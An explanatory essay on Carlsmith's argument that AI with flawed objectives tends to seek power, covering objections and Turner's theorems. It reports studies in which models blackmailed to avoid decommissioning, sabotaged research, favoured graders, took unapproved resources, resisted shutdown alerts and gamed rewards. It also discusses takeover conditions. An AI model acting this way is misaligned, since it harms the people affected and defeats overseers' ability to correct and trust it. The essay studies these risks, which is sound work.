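# Carlsmith's argument that AI systems with broadly scoped objectives will seek power by default

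## How does Carlsmith get from an AI's objectives to power-seeking?

In discussions of AI risk, power-seeking means behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps the means of getting things done, such as money, computing power, influence over people, or its own continued operation. The worry is that advanced systems might behave this way without being asked to, because such means help with many goals. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call this the Problem of Power-Seeking in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk. The idea goes back at least to Stephen Omohundro (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 and 2014.

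*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is one of the most detailed statements of the argument. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report for his employer, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, to examine what he took to be the core argument for concern. He made it public in April 2021 and posted it on arXiv in 2022. In March 2023, he announced a version less than half as long in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2023), written for the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. In 2025 he revised the argument, adding conditions that a system must meet before it would act on an incentive to seek power.

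The report of 2021 has six premises, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true. In plain words:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, that make plans, and that understand what power would do for them.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems of this kind that would never seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
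4. Some of the systems in use meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, and with large effects, say more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until, taken together, it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which means roughly that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

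Carlsmith chose 2070 to remind readers that they or their children should live to see whether the claims come true. He does not assume that AI improves in a sudden leap or that a single system comes to rule the world.

Premises 3 and 4 depend on the idea that a system with the wrong objective will tend to seek power, though none of the six premises states this outright. Without it, a flawed objective would be an ordinary engineering fault. A crashed plane stays where it fell, and even nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up, is not trying to spread. Carlsmith thinks that a system that does not seek power can do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and that it will not resist when people step in. A system that works to keep and extend its power is a different sort of problem because it acts against the people trying to correct it.

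### Which systems the argument is about

Carlsmith calls the systems in premise 1 APS systems, for advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at a high level, bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. This is a lower bar than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", since one such set of tasks is enough. He includes this condition to pick out systems whose power-seeking would be worth worrying about, and relies on the other two properties to explain why they would seek power.

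Agentic planning is making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. A clear example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. For Carlsmith, a system qualifies if it does something similar enough that we can predict its behaviour in the same terms. It need not contain an explicit formula for its objective or maximise expected utility, and its objectives may change from one situation to another. A thermostat does not qualify, because it does nothing close to planning. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it writes the plan to further an objective of its own.

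Strategic awareness depends on what a planner's world model covers. A strategically aware planner could answer questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as humans can, and it would use the same model to plan. A system can plan well without strategic awareness. AlphaGo, the program DeepMind built to play the board game Go, plans extremely well, but it could not plan to acquire more processors, even if they would improve its play, because its world model covers only the game.

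Carlsmith thinks the main reason people might build systems with all three properties is that they would be useful. Running a company or a programme of experiments, for example, seems to require planning and an understanding of how the world works. He adds that training a system on large amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep the system ignorant of its situation, and that training for something else might produce planning as a by-product. He is wary of his own reasoning here, because people have often been wrong to assume that a machine will need the same abilities humans use for a task.

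### From a flawed objective to power

Carlsmith calls an AI system's behaviour "misaligned" only when it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A system designed to make money on the stock market might lose money because it misjudged a share price. This behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, because the system was still pursuing the intended objective. Carlsmith compares the two kinds of failure to an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company. Misaligned power-seeking is an active effort to gain or keep power, in ways the designers did not intend, that comes from a problem with the system's objectives.

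Carlsmith loosely defines power as whatever is useful in a given environment to many agents with widely different objectives, such as money or influence in ours. He also suggests thinking of power as having options. An agent that can reach six of ten possible outcomes is more likely to find its favourite among them than an agent that can reach two. He says "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking".

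His hypothesis, which he calls Instrumental Convergence, concerns an APS system whose misaligned behaviour involves strategically aware planning for a problematic objective. In general and by default, he holds, we should expect such a system to be liable to misaligned power-seeking too. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. In some situation, the system is planning in pursuit of a flawed objective.
2. In that situation, gaining or keeping some kind of power would promote the objective.
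3. The system's model of the world puts it in a position to recognise this.
4. So we should expect it, by default, to seek that power.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Carlsmith says that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", and his definition of power makes it easy to see why. But something that helps with a wide variety of objectives need not help with every one. Bales and colleagues point out that resources are of little use to an agent whose goal is to do nothing. Showing that the step usually holds therefore requires looking at what particular kinds of power are useful for. Carlsmith uses a list from Bostrom and Omohundro: staying in existence, keeping one's present objectives, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. If someone switches an agent off or gives it a different goal, it will usually do less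 for the goal it had before. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk to a Harvard student group in March 2022, Carlsmith gave two further grounds for the hypothesis, the human fondness for money and Alexander Turner's theorems.

Power is also useful to a system with a good objective, but Carlsmith's argument requires a flawed one because, as he explains in a footnote, a good objective can itself determine which ways of getting power are acceptable. If a system's objective includes not stealing, for example, theft is a poor way to fund its work. A flawed objective may lack this protection.

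The third and fourth steps seem almost too easy, and Carlsmith is uneasy about them because he tried to build the validity of such predictions into his definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness. Someone could, without noticing, use a weak notion of planning to argue that such systems are coming and a strong one to argue that they will seek power. He considers this one of the most likely ways for his abstractions to mislead. He also sketches a version of the argument that doesn't refer to agents. If a system reliably produces a certain kind of outcome across many complex situations, and we should expect it to do so in a new situation where power would help, then we should expect it to seek power there. But training may have rewarded the outcome only when nobody observed power-seeking, which would weaken this version. Carlsmith thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on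 planning.

### An empirical claim, and an electrical grid

Carlsmith states that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim about a wide range of APS systems, not a conceptual truth. In principle, an APS system could plan in pursuit of a bad objective without ever seeking power. He illustrates the issue with three versions of an example in which an AI is in charge of an electrical grid.

In the simplest version, the designers want the AI to send electricity to both town A and town B. Because of a flaw in its objectives, it sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and may badly harm people in town B, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. The operators can notice the fault and take the system off the grid.

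Now suppose the AI also seeks control. It hacks into other computers to better calculate how to get electricity to town A, or it resists when the operators try to remove its influence over the grid. Its objective is the same, but it now treats computing power and its own position as means to that objective, which makes it much more dangerous in Carlsmith's view.

The remaining version keeps the hypothesis empirical. The AI has a broad understanding of the world and plans strategically for town A, but it does not consider plans that involve seeking power. Training might produce such a system, because developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can see, and this could instil habits of thought that steer away from it even while other flaws persist. Carlsmith says that this would be great news, but he calls it "a delicate dance" and doubts that it is easy, because the system would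 have to repeatedly overlook a fact that it is well placed to notice and that bears directly on its objectives.

Carlsmith discusses a human parallel that he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most people hardly ever consider plans that involve murder, perhaps because their upbringing trained them not to. Carlsmith replies that murder rarely serves most people's objectives anyway, since they object to it in itself and would face serious consequences, so they lose nothing by not considering it. He expects people to consider it more often where it regularly serves their objectives. This is plausible, though he offers no evidence for it. For the grid AI, we would want to know how well a trained habit holds up when breaking it would serve the AI's objectives.

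The example also shows that the hypothesis has a weaker and a stronger reading. In the report, Carlsmith concludes that a flawed planner will be "less-than-fully PS-aligned", meaning that it would seek power in a misaligned way on at least one physically possible input, though that input might never come up. On this weaker reading, the grid AI would seize control in some conceivable circumstances. In the talk, Carlsmith made the stronger claim that misaligned behaviour on some inputs strongly suggests misaligned power-seeking on those same inputs. If so, we should expect the grid AI to seize control in the very storms in which it neglects town B. Safety ultimately depends on what Carlsmith calls practical PS-alignment, the absence of misaligned power-seeking on the inputs a system will in fact receive, and we cannot tell from the weaker reading alone whether a system has it.

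### The hide-and-seek experiment

Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment as evidence from existing systems. Researchers trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with blocks and ramps that the players could move and fix in place. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team earned reward for touching the objects.

The teams still learned to control the objects. The hiders blocked the seekers out of the room with blocks that they locked in place, and the seekers learned to get in using a ramp. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside the room. In another environment, the seekers found a way to "surf" on boxes, and the hiders responded by locking every box and ramp before the seekers could reach them. A ramp has no obvious direct use for a hider, but controlling it keeps the seekers from using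 it. Carlsmith suggests that a similar dynamic could arise between AI systems and humans.

Carlsmith describes the result as a rudimentary case of AIs "discovering" that resources are useful. He notes that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the players were doing, if any. The researchers were also not trying to discourage the players from seizing objects; as far as he could tell, they had set up the experiment to see whether tool use would emerge. The experiment therefore supports the claim that controlling resources can be useful even when it is not part of the goal, and that AIs can learn this through training. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps, in which a system works out from its model of the world that power would help and acts accordingly, because trial and error over many games could have produced the same behaviour without such reasoning.

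### How far an objective reaches

Carlsmith writes of "problematic objectives" and explicitly says that an agentic planner's objectives need not be long-term. The phrase "broadly scoped" suggests that his argument applies only to systems with vast ambitions, but it appears nowhere in the report, which uses "broad-scope" only to describe models of the world.

The term "broadly-scoped" comes from Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, who define broadly-scoped goals as those that apply to "long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks, or unprecedented situations". They explain why scope matters with a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. A robot whose only goal is to fetch one coffee has a reason to survive only until the errand is done. A goal that spanned years and continents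 would give it reasons to survive and gather resources over the same span. Ngo and colleagues also give reasons to expect such goals. Developers may train systems directly on long tasks such as running an organisation, and a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent. They mention InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French. This shows a goal, or something like one, extending to a new language, which is much less than extending over decades.

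The report comes closest to discussing scope in a short section headed "Myopia", which deals with time. A myopic objective concerns only the near future; in his talk, Carlsmith gave the example of a system that cares only about the next five minutes. He thinks longer horizons strengthen the incentive to seek power for several reasons. They give a system more time to acquire power that people are not handing over, and more time to use it. They can justify a temporary sacrifice, such as behaving well during testing in order to be released later. A system with long-term objectives is also more likely to want to keep power, whereas a myopic one may give it up once it has served its purpose.

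Carlsmith thinks myopia could therefore well make AI systems safer. It does not guarantee safety, because a very capable system could do great harm in a short time, and the span that counts as safe may shrink as systems become able to do more in it. He also sees two obstacles to keeping systems myopic. The first is that people and institutions have long-term goals, and will want machines to run factories and pursue political outcomes for them. They could split the work into short tasks and keep humans in charge overall, but competition will push them towards fuller automation. The second is that developers do not write a system's objectives into it directly, and training on tasks with many successive steps seems likely to produce longer horizons by default. However, a short horizon is a fairly coarse property, and may be easier to instil and check for than a full set of good values.

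Carlsmith says much less about how much of the world an objective covers than about how far into the future it extends. He briefly mentions that designers might aim for objectives that penalise high-impact actions or that benefit less from additional resources. This would be relevant to the grid AI, whose objective is narrow in space but might still be better served by ever more computing power. Scope therefore affects how many situations give a system a reason to seek power, and how much power would be worth having, but it is not a condition of the argument as Carlsmith states it in 2021.

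### Are people power-hungry?

Humans are the one familiar example of strategically aware planners, and most of them do not seem intent on gaining power. They want food, shelter and safety, and many people see the pursuit of power beyond that as a sign of unusual greed or ambition. Carlsmith cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that no law makes intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors" and offers women as the counterexample. According to this objection, if people can plan and understand the world without seeking power, then those abilities are not what makes an agent seek it.

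Carlsmith accepts that whether an agent seeks power in practice depends on its abilities, objectives and circumstances together. Most people live among others of roughly equal ability, under laws and social pressures, and with moral commitments that rule out many routes to power. Most would gain little by devoting their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the likely return on the effort is too low. But most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. On this view, they have uses for the money but lack an easy way to get it.

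The cheque example is a good answer to the claim that ordinary people have no use for power. It does less to show that an AI system would behave dangerously, since picking up a cheque harms nobody and breaks no rule. It also makes the incentive depend on how much effort and risk gaining power involves, so a closely supervised AI with modest abilities might find misaligned power-seeking as unattractive as most of us find founding a company. Carlsmith accepts this, and he thinks the restraint of ordinary people hints at how one might keep imperfect systems in check. This is only limited reassurance, because an AI far better than its supervisors at hacking or persuasion could gain power with much less effort and risk.

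Another objection is that humans seek power only because evolution often selected their ancestors for it, a history AI systems will not share. Carlsmith replies that his argument rests on power being useful for pursuing objectives, whatever the planner's history, and not on the fact that humans seek it. He adds that some ways of training AI resemble evolution anyway, such as having many systems compete in a shared environment.

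But Carlsmith finds a better point in the objection, which is that AI developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately try to produce agents that don't seek power. It may not be very hard to train systems out of unintended power-seeking across a wide enough range of situations. Nothing in the argument from objectives to power-seeking rules this out.

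## When does a use for power become a decision to seek it?

An AI may have a use for power and still not seek it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
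- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization considers goals one at a time, while Goal Pursuit is about agents that have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim than either. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to gain total control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would fail, but also because most people find the prospect unappealing. Anyone arguing for existential risk on these grounds would have to show that AI agents care so little about the consequences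 that they would accept human disempowerment in order to gain power.

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith similarly writes that people often leave the idea of instrumental convergence "too amorphous", as he did in his own earlier work. One part of an AI's motivations may give it some incentive to seek power, but what it does depends on all of its motivations and on the options open to it.

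### What has to hold before an AI goes rogue

Carlsmith says an AI "goes rogue" when it seeks to gain or keep power in problematic and unintended ways. He sorts the prerequisites for this into three groups, which concern the AI's agency, motivations and incentives.

To meet the agency prerequisites, an AI must be able to plan, and its planning must drive what it does in the case at hand. It must also stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, which people often fail to do when they resolve to go to the gym every day. Finally, it must consider a rogue option at all. The grid AI doesn't meet this last condition, because it never thinks of seizing control. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this, because if the AI would choose a rogue option once it thought of one, our safety would depend on a very intelligent system continuing to make a mistake.

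The motivation prerequisites are that the AI cares at least a little about some outcome in the world and looks far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. A myopic AI may not look that far ahead.

The incentive prerequisites are that going rogue makes sense overall from the AI's point of view. Carlsmith simplifies the choice to one between the AI's best rogue option and its best non-rogue option, and names four factors that decide it:

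- **Satisfaction:** how good the non-rogue option is by the AI's lights.
- **Ambition:** how much the AI values the power it would have if it succeeded.
- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there.
- **Failure aversion:** how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present job and salary, how much she would value the money if she had to live on the run, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

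Carlsmith expects advanced AI agents to meet the agency and motivation prerequisites by default, or come close, because companies want AI systems that can do the work of a good employee. He is less sure about the time horizon, because many useful tasks are short and he sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the unlimited future, though he expects demand for help with longer-term goals. He finds the case for the incentive prerequisites much less clear, even for superintelligent agents.

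### The choice in numbers

A simple formula can illustrate how the four factors interact. It is not Carlsmith's own, and he does not assume that an AI strictly maximises expected value or has consistent preferences. Suppose that an AI goes rogue if

p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > S

where p is its chance of success, A the value it places on the power gained, I the cost to it of the path, F the value of failure and S the value of the best non-rogue option. Let A = 100, F = −40 and S = 40.

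| Chance of success (p) | Cost of the path (I) | Value of going rogue | Does it exceed S = 40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | No |
| 0.99 | 30 | 68.9 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 80 | 19.4 | No |
| 0.99 | 10 | 88.7 | Yes |

The AI's desire for power is the same in the first two rows. At even odds of success, the risk of failure deters it from going rogue. With I at 30, it goes rogue only if its chance of success exceeds about 73%. In the third row, success is almost certain, but the AI doesn't go rogue because it strongly dislikes what it would have to do. The fourth row shows what happens if it then finds another path that it hardly objects to.

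Developers could work on any of these quantities. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do and what the consequences would be. He thinks writers on alignment focus too much on the extremes, where an AI is either trustworthy with any amount of power or unable to do harm whatever it wants. Societies use both kinds of control to prevent crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

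Developers could also raise S. If the non-rogue option were worth 70 to the AI, the AI would choose it even in the second row. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends something like this for unintended wants that take little to satisfy, partly because an AI that already has what it wants gains less by disempowering its developers.

### An AI that could hardly fail

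Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology or other resources large enough to make complete world domination achievable. Carlsmith observes that much of the classic writing on AI risk is about a superintelligent AI with such an advantage. He considers a slightly stronger case, in which the AI could take over very easily and in a great many ways.

If takeover is easy, p is close to 1 and aversion to failure hardly matters. If there are many ways to take over, the AI can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. For example, an AI with a firm constraint against lying might find a way to mislead people that doesn't count as lying by its own internal definition. Once F and I drop out, the formula reduces to whether A exceeds S, and the AI needs to see only some advantage in having taken over. Bostrom's extreme example is an AI that has to make a single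 paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure that it has succeeded.

The classic argument is therefore strongest for such an AI. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) uses formal methods to reach a related conclusion, that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict what artificial agents do if they have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

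An AI with many paths to power still might not seek it. Having many paths helps it get around objections to particular means, such as lying or killing, but not an objection to the result. Thorstad would presumably turn down even a painless and legal way to disempower humanity, because he cares about the people who would lose by it. In the illustration, such an objection lowers A on every path. If A fell to 30, even the path with I = 10 would be worth only 19.4, well below S. Carlsmith allows for this when he suggests making an AI averse to such power however it is gained. He also thinks that developers with good control over an AI's inhibitions might be able to block most paths by making it averse to lying, manipulation, hacking and anything people would not approve of at the time.

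If an AI lacks a decisive advantage, whether it seeks power depends on the details of its options and motivations. In the illustration, going rogue is worth −38.9 when the chance of success is 1% and I is 30. Carlsmith says ordinary training might well leave AI systems uninterested in a 1% chance of taking over the world that required much lying, stealing and murder, even if ruling the world would serve one of their goals.

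Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if AI capabilities rose extremely fast. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, some of them working to improve security and monitor the new agent, and rival projects would be close behind.

These defences would leave humanity dependent on other powerful AI systems, which might also go rogue, together or separately. Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability conditions" for situations in which humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to take it, because people succeed in restricting the systems' options, or both. He thinks we are heading for such a situation, and that it will be much harder to avoid than a single dominant AI. Takeover by several systems needs more explaining, though. If they act together, they must be able to coordinate,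 and each must prefer its share of the gains to what it could get by cooperating with humans.

### Can training supply the right motivations?

If humanity's safety may come to depend on the objectives of AI systems, it matters how well developers can shape those objectives. Carlsmith's 2021 report describes two difficulties, which he calls "problems with proxies" and "problems with search."

A proxy is an objective that usually correlates with what the designers want but can diverge from it. When researchers rewarded an AI in a boat-racing game for hitting green blocks along the course, it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, positioned its hand so that it only appeared to the human to be holding the object. Carlsmith expects such mismatches to become harder to foresee as systems find solutions that people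 would not think of.

The problem with search can arise even when the reward is right. Training selects systems that score well, but it doesn't directly set the objectives that lead them to do so. Suppose developers reward an AI for reaching the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The AI might learn to look for green arrows. In a new maze with the arrow somewhere else, it would go to the arrow, even though the developers rewarded it only for reaching the exit.

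Thorstad accepts that both things will happen to some degree. But an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would also count as misaligned, and it would not threaten humanity. A catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or one that values something else so much that achieving it outweighs the harm. Thorstad doubts that training will go this wrong, because language models have a good grasp of moral reasons and of what people mean.

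Thorstad tests this on a story by Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, then asked whether it would infect all living humans to speed up its research. The model answered that it would not, since its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

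Carlsmith anticipated this kind of reply in 2021. He expects advanced systems to understand what people want, because this makes them more capable. The difficulty is getting them to pursue what people want for its own sake. Sophisticated agents trained to obtain bananas in a world full of humans, for example, might come to understand very well what humans mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever this earned them bananas. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence of the understanding Carlsmith expects, but weaker evidence about motivation, because the model was only answering a question and had no trials to run.

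### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* study bears directly on this dispute. Researchers at the company, which makes the Claude models, wrote fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its goal only by doing harm. The models tended to choose ethical means when these were available, but consistently chose harm over failure when they were not. In one scenario, a model with the goal of serving American interests faced decommissioning and could try to prevent this by blackmailing a man over his affair. Models that did so often reasoned that decommissioning would end their ability to serve the goal, which is the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. In one such case, the model noted that its plan could count as blackmail, but went ahead anyway.

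In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) then looked for training that would change this behaviour. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in three tests that gave it chances to commit blackmail, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. Training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

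A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked as well as examples resembling the tests. It took about 3 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) instead of about 85 million. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

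These results give Thorstad's optimism some support, since moral reasons changed what the models did in situations unlike those in their training. They also show that a good test score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the tests, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues add that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

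### Behaving well for the grader

A model might also behave well because it expects good behaviour to earn a high score, just as the agents in Carlsmith's example behave well to get bananas. To measure this, researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research changed what models believed about their graders, the processes that score a model's output (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then wrote list comprehensions much more often than the second, the model was favouring the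 grader's preference over the other authority's.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. None of these versions had safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. When the choice was between two other authorities, such as the user and the developer, the difference stayed comparatively small throughout.

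The same happened with honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without that tool. In the late version of o3, whether the model kept its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it did in the early version. To check their method, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

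This is good evidence that the problem with search is real, since training that rewarded success seems to have taught o3 to care about the grader's verdict. It also complicates the Anthropic results, because a model that follows the grader could do well on an alignment test for the wrong reason. But the o3 versions had no safety training, so we can't tell from the experiment how far released models behave this way. Wanting a high score is also different from wanting power. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes ways that wanting a high score might lead to human disempowerment, but acknowledges that the analysis is speculative.

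### Agents with ordinary jobs

Two benchmarks from 2026 test more directly whether language models seek power during ordinary tasks. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one job, a team's cloud-computing budget was running out, and the model could take credits from another team without the required approval. Some shortcuts involved gaining resources or resisting shutdown, while others were only loosely related to power. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

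The researchers also varied the circumstances, and the results fit Carlsmith's framework quite well. When they blocked the official route, which makes the non-rogue option much less satisfying, shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. In versions where the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it was useless for the task. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck cut shortcuts on the blocked tasks from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18. Usefulness affected what the models did, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

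Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and checked whether the models took actions such as giving themselves unneeded access or hiding what they had done. Across 2,800 tasks, the researchers confirmed 40 cases of power-seeking, with corrected rates from 0 to 5.6% per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, which they attribute partly to confusion about which task it was supposed to do. When they explicitly told that model to seek power, their method detected it in every run, so the low rates are probably not due to the method missing obvious cases.

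These rates exclude resistance to goal modification, which Azarm and colleagues recorded separately. They sometimes sent the model a security alert, with an agreed code, telling it to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts as attempts to manipulate it, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Suspicion of forged orders is sensible in a system administrator and quite different from wanting to stay in power, but either would cause the same problem for an operator who urgently needed to stop the system.

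Both benchmarks used short tasks with little power to gain, so their results are weak evidence of what a model would do with a real chance of gaining a lot. Azarm and colleagues suggest tests that last days or weeks, which would give a model time to build up control over its environment.

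## Do the mathematical theorems on power-seeking support the argument?

Carlsmith argues informally for instrumental convergence. He wants to avoid relying on models of "utility function maximization", in which an agent always chooses the best outcome by some fixed measure. But he refers readers to what he calls a formal version of a similar argument, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. With a proof that seeking power serves most goals, Carlsmith would no longer have to rely on intuition and a list of examples for the second step of his reasoning, that power would promote a flawed objective.

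### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, and the agent's action determines, perhaps with some randomness, which state comes next. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. When γ is near 1, distant rewards get almost full weight. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

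They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A person who is tied up has little power in this sense, since they could not pursue most goals very well.

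A state's power is an average over reward functions, so it depends on which reward functions we include. If we include only one that rewards being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that hold whichever reward function we start with. They take a reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and call the resulting collection its orbit. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second.

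The proof pairs reward functions within an orbit. Suppose that going right gives an agent copies of all the options it would have on the left, plus some others. Whenever a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes right better. At least as many reward functions in the orbit therefore favor right as favor left.

### Shutdown or three other endings

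Suppose an agent can either shut down, which is a single end state, or stay on and then choose among three other end states. Its objective is its long-run average reward, so only the end state matters. Each of the four end states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the agent can reach three of them by staying on, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. The expected reward for shutting down is 1/2. An agent that stays on can take the best of three rewards, and the expected maximum of n such draws is n/(n + 1), or 3/4 for three draws. These expected rewards, 1/2 and 3/4, are the POWER of the two positions.

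The uniform distribution isn't essential. Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, and staying on is better in the other 18. With 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of three, staying on would be better in 99% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one fixed state, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

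The paper's definition of power does not by itself imply that optimal agents seek power. In one small environment with uniformly distributed rewards, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the alternative leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

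The theorem applies to optimal policies in a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, but point out that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks are only partly observable. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

A bigger problem is that the theorem counts possible goals, and training does not choose among them at random. In the example, a random reward function favours staying on with probability 3/4. The probability that a trained AI will want to stay on can differ, because its developers may have worked hard to produce one that accepts shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still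 be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

Even if we know the reward function, we may not know what a trained agent wants, as the AI that learned to follow green arrows illustrates. According to a footnote in a later version of the paper, the paper assumes that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, which is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and untrue in others.

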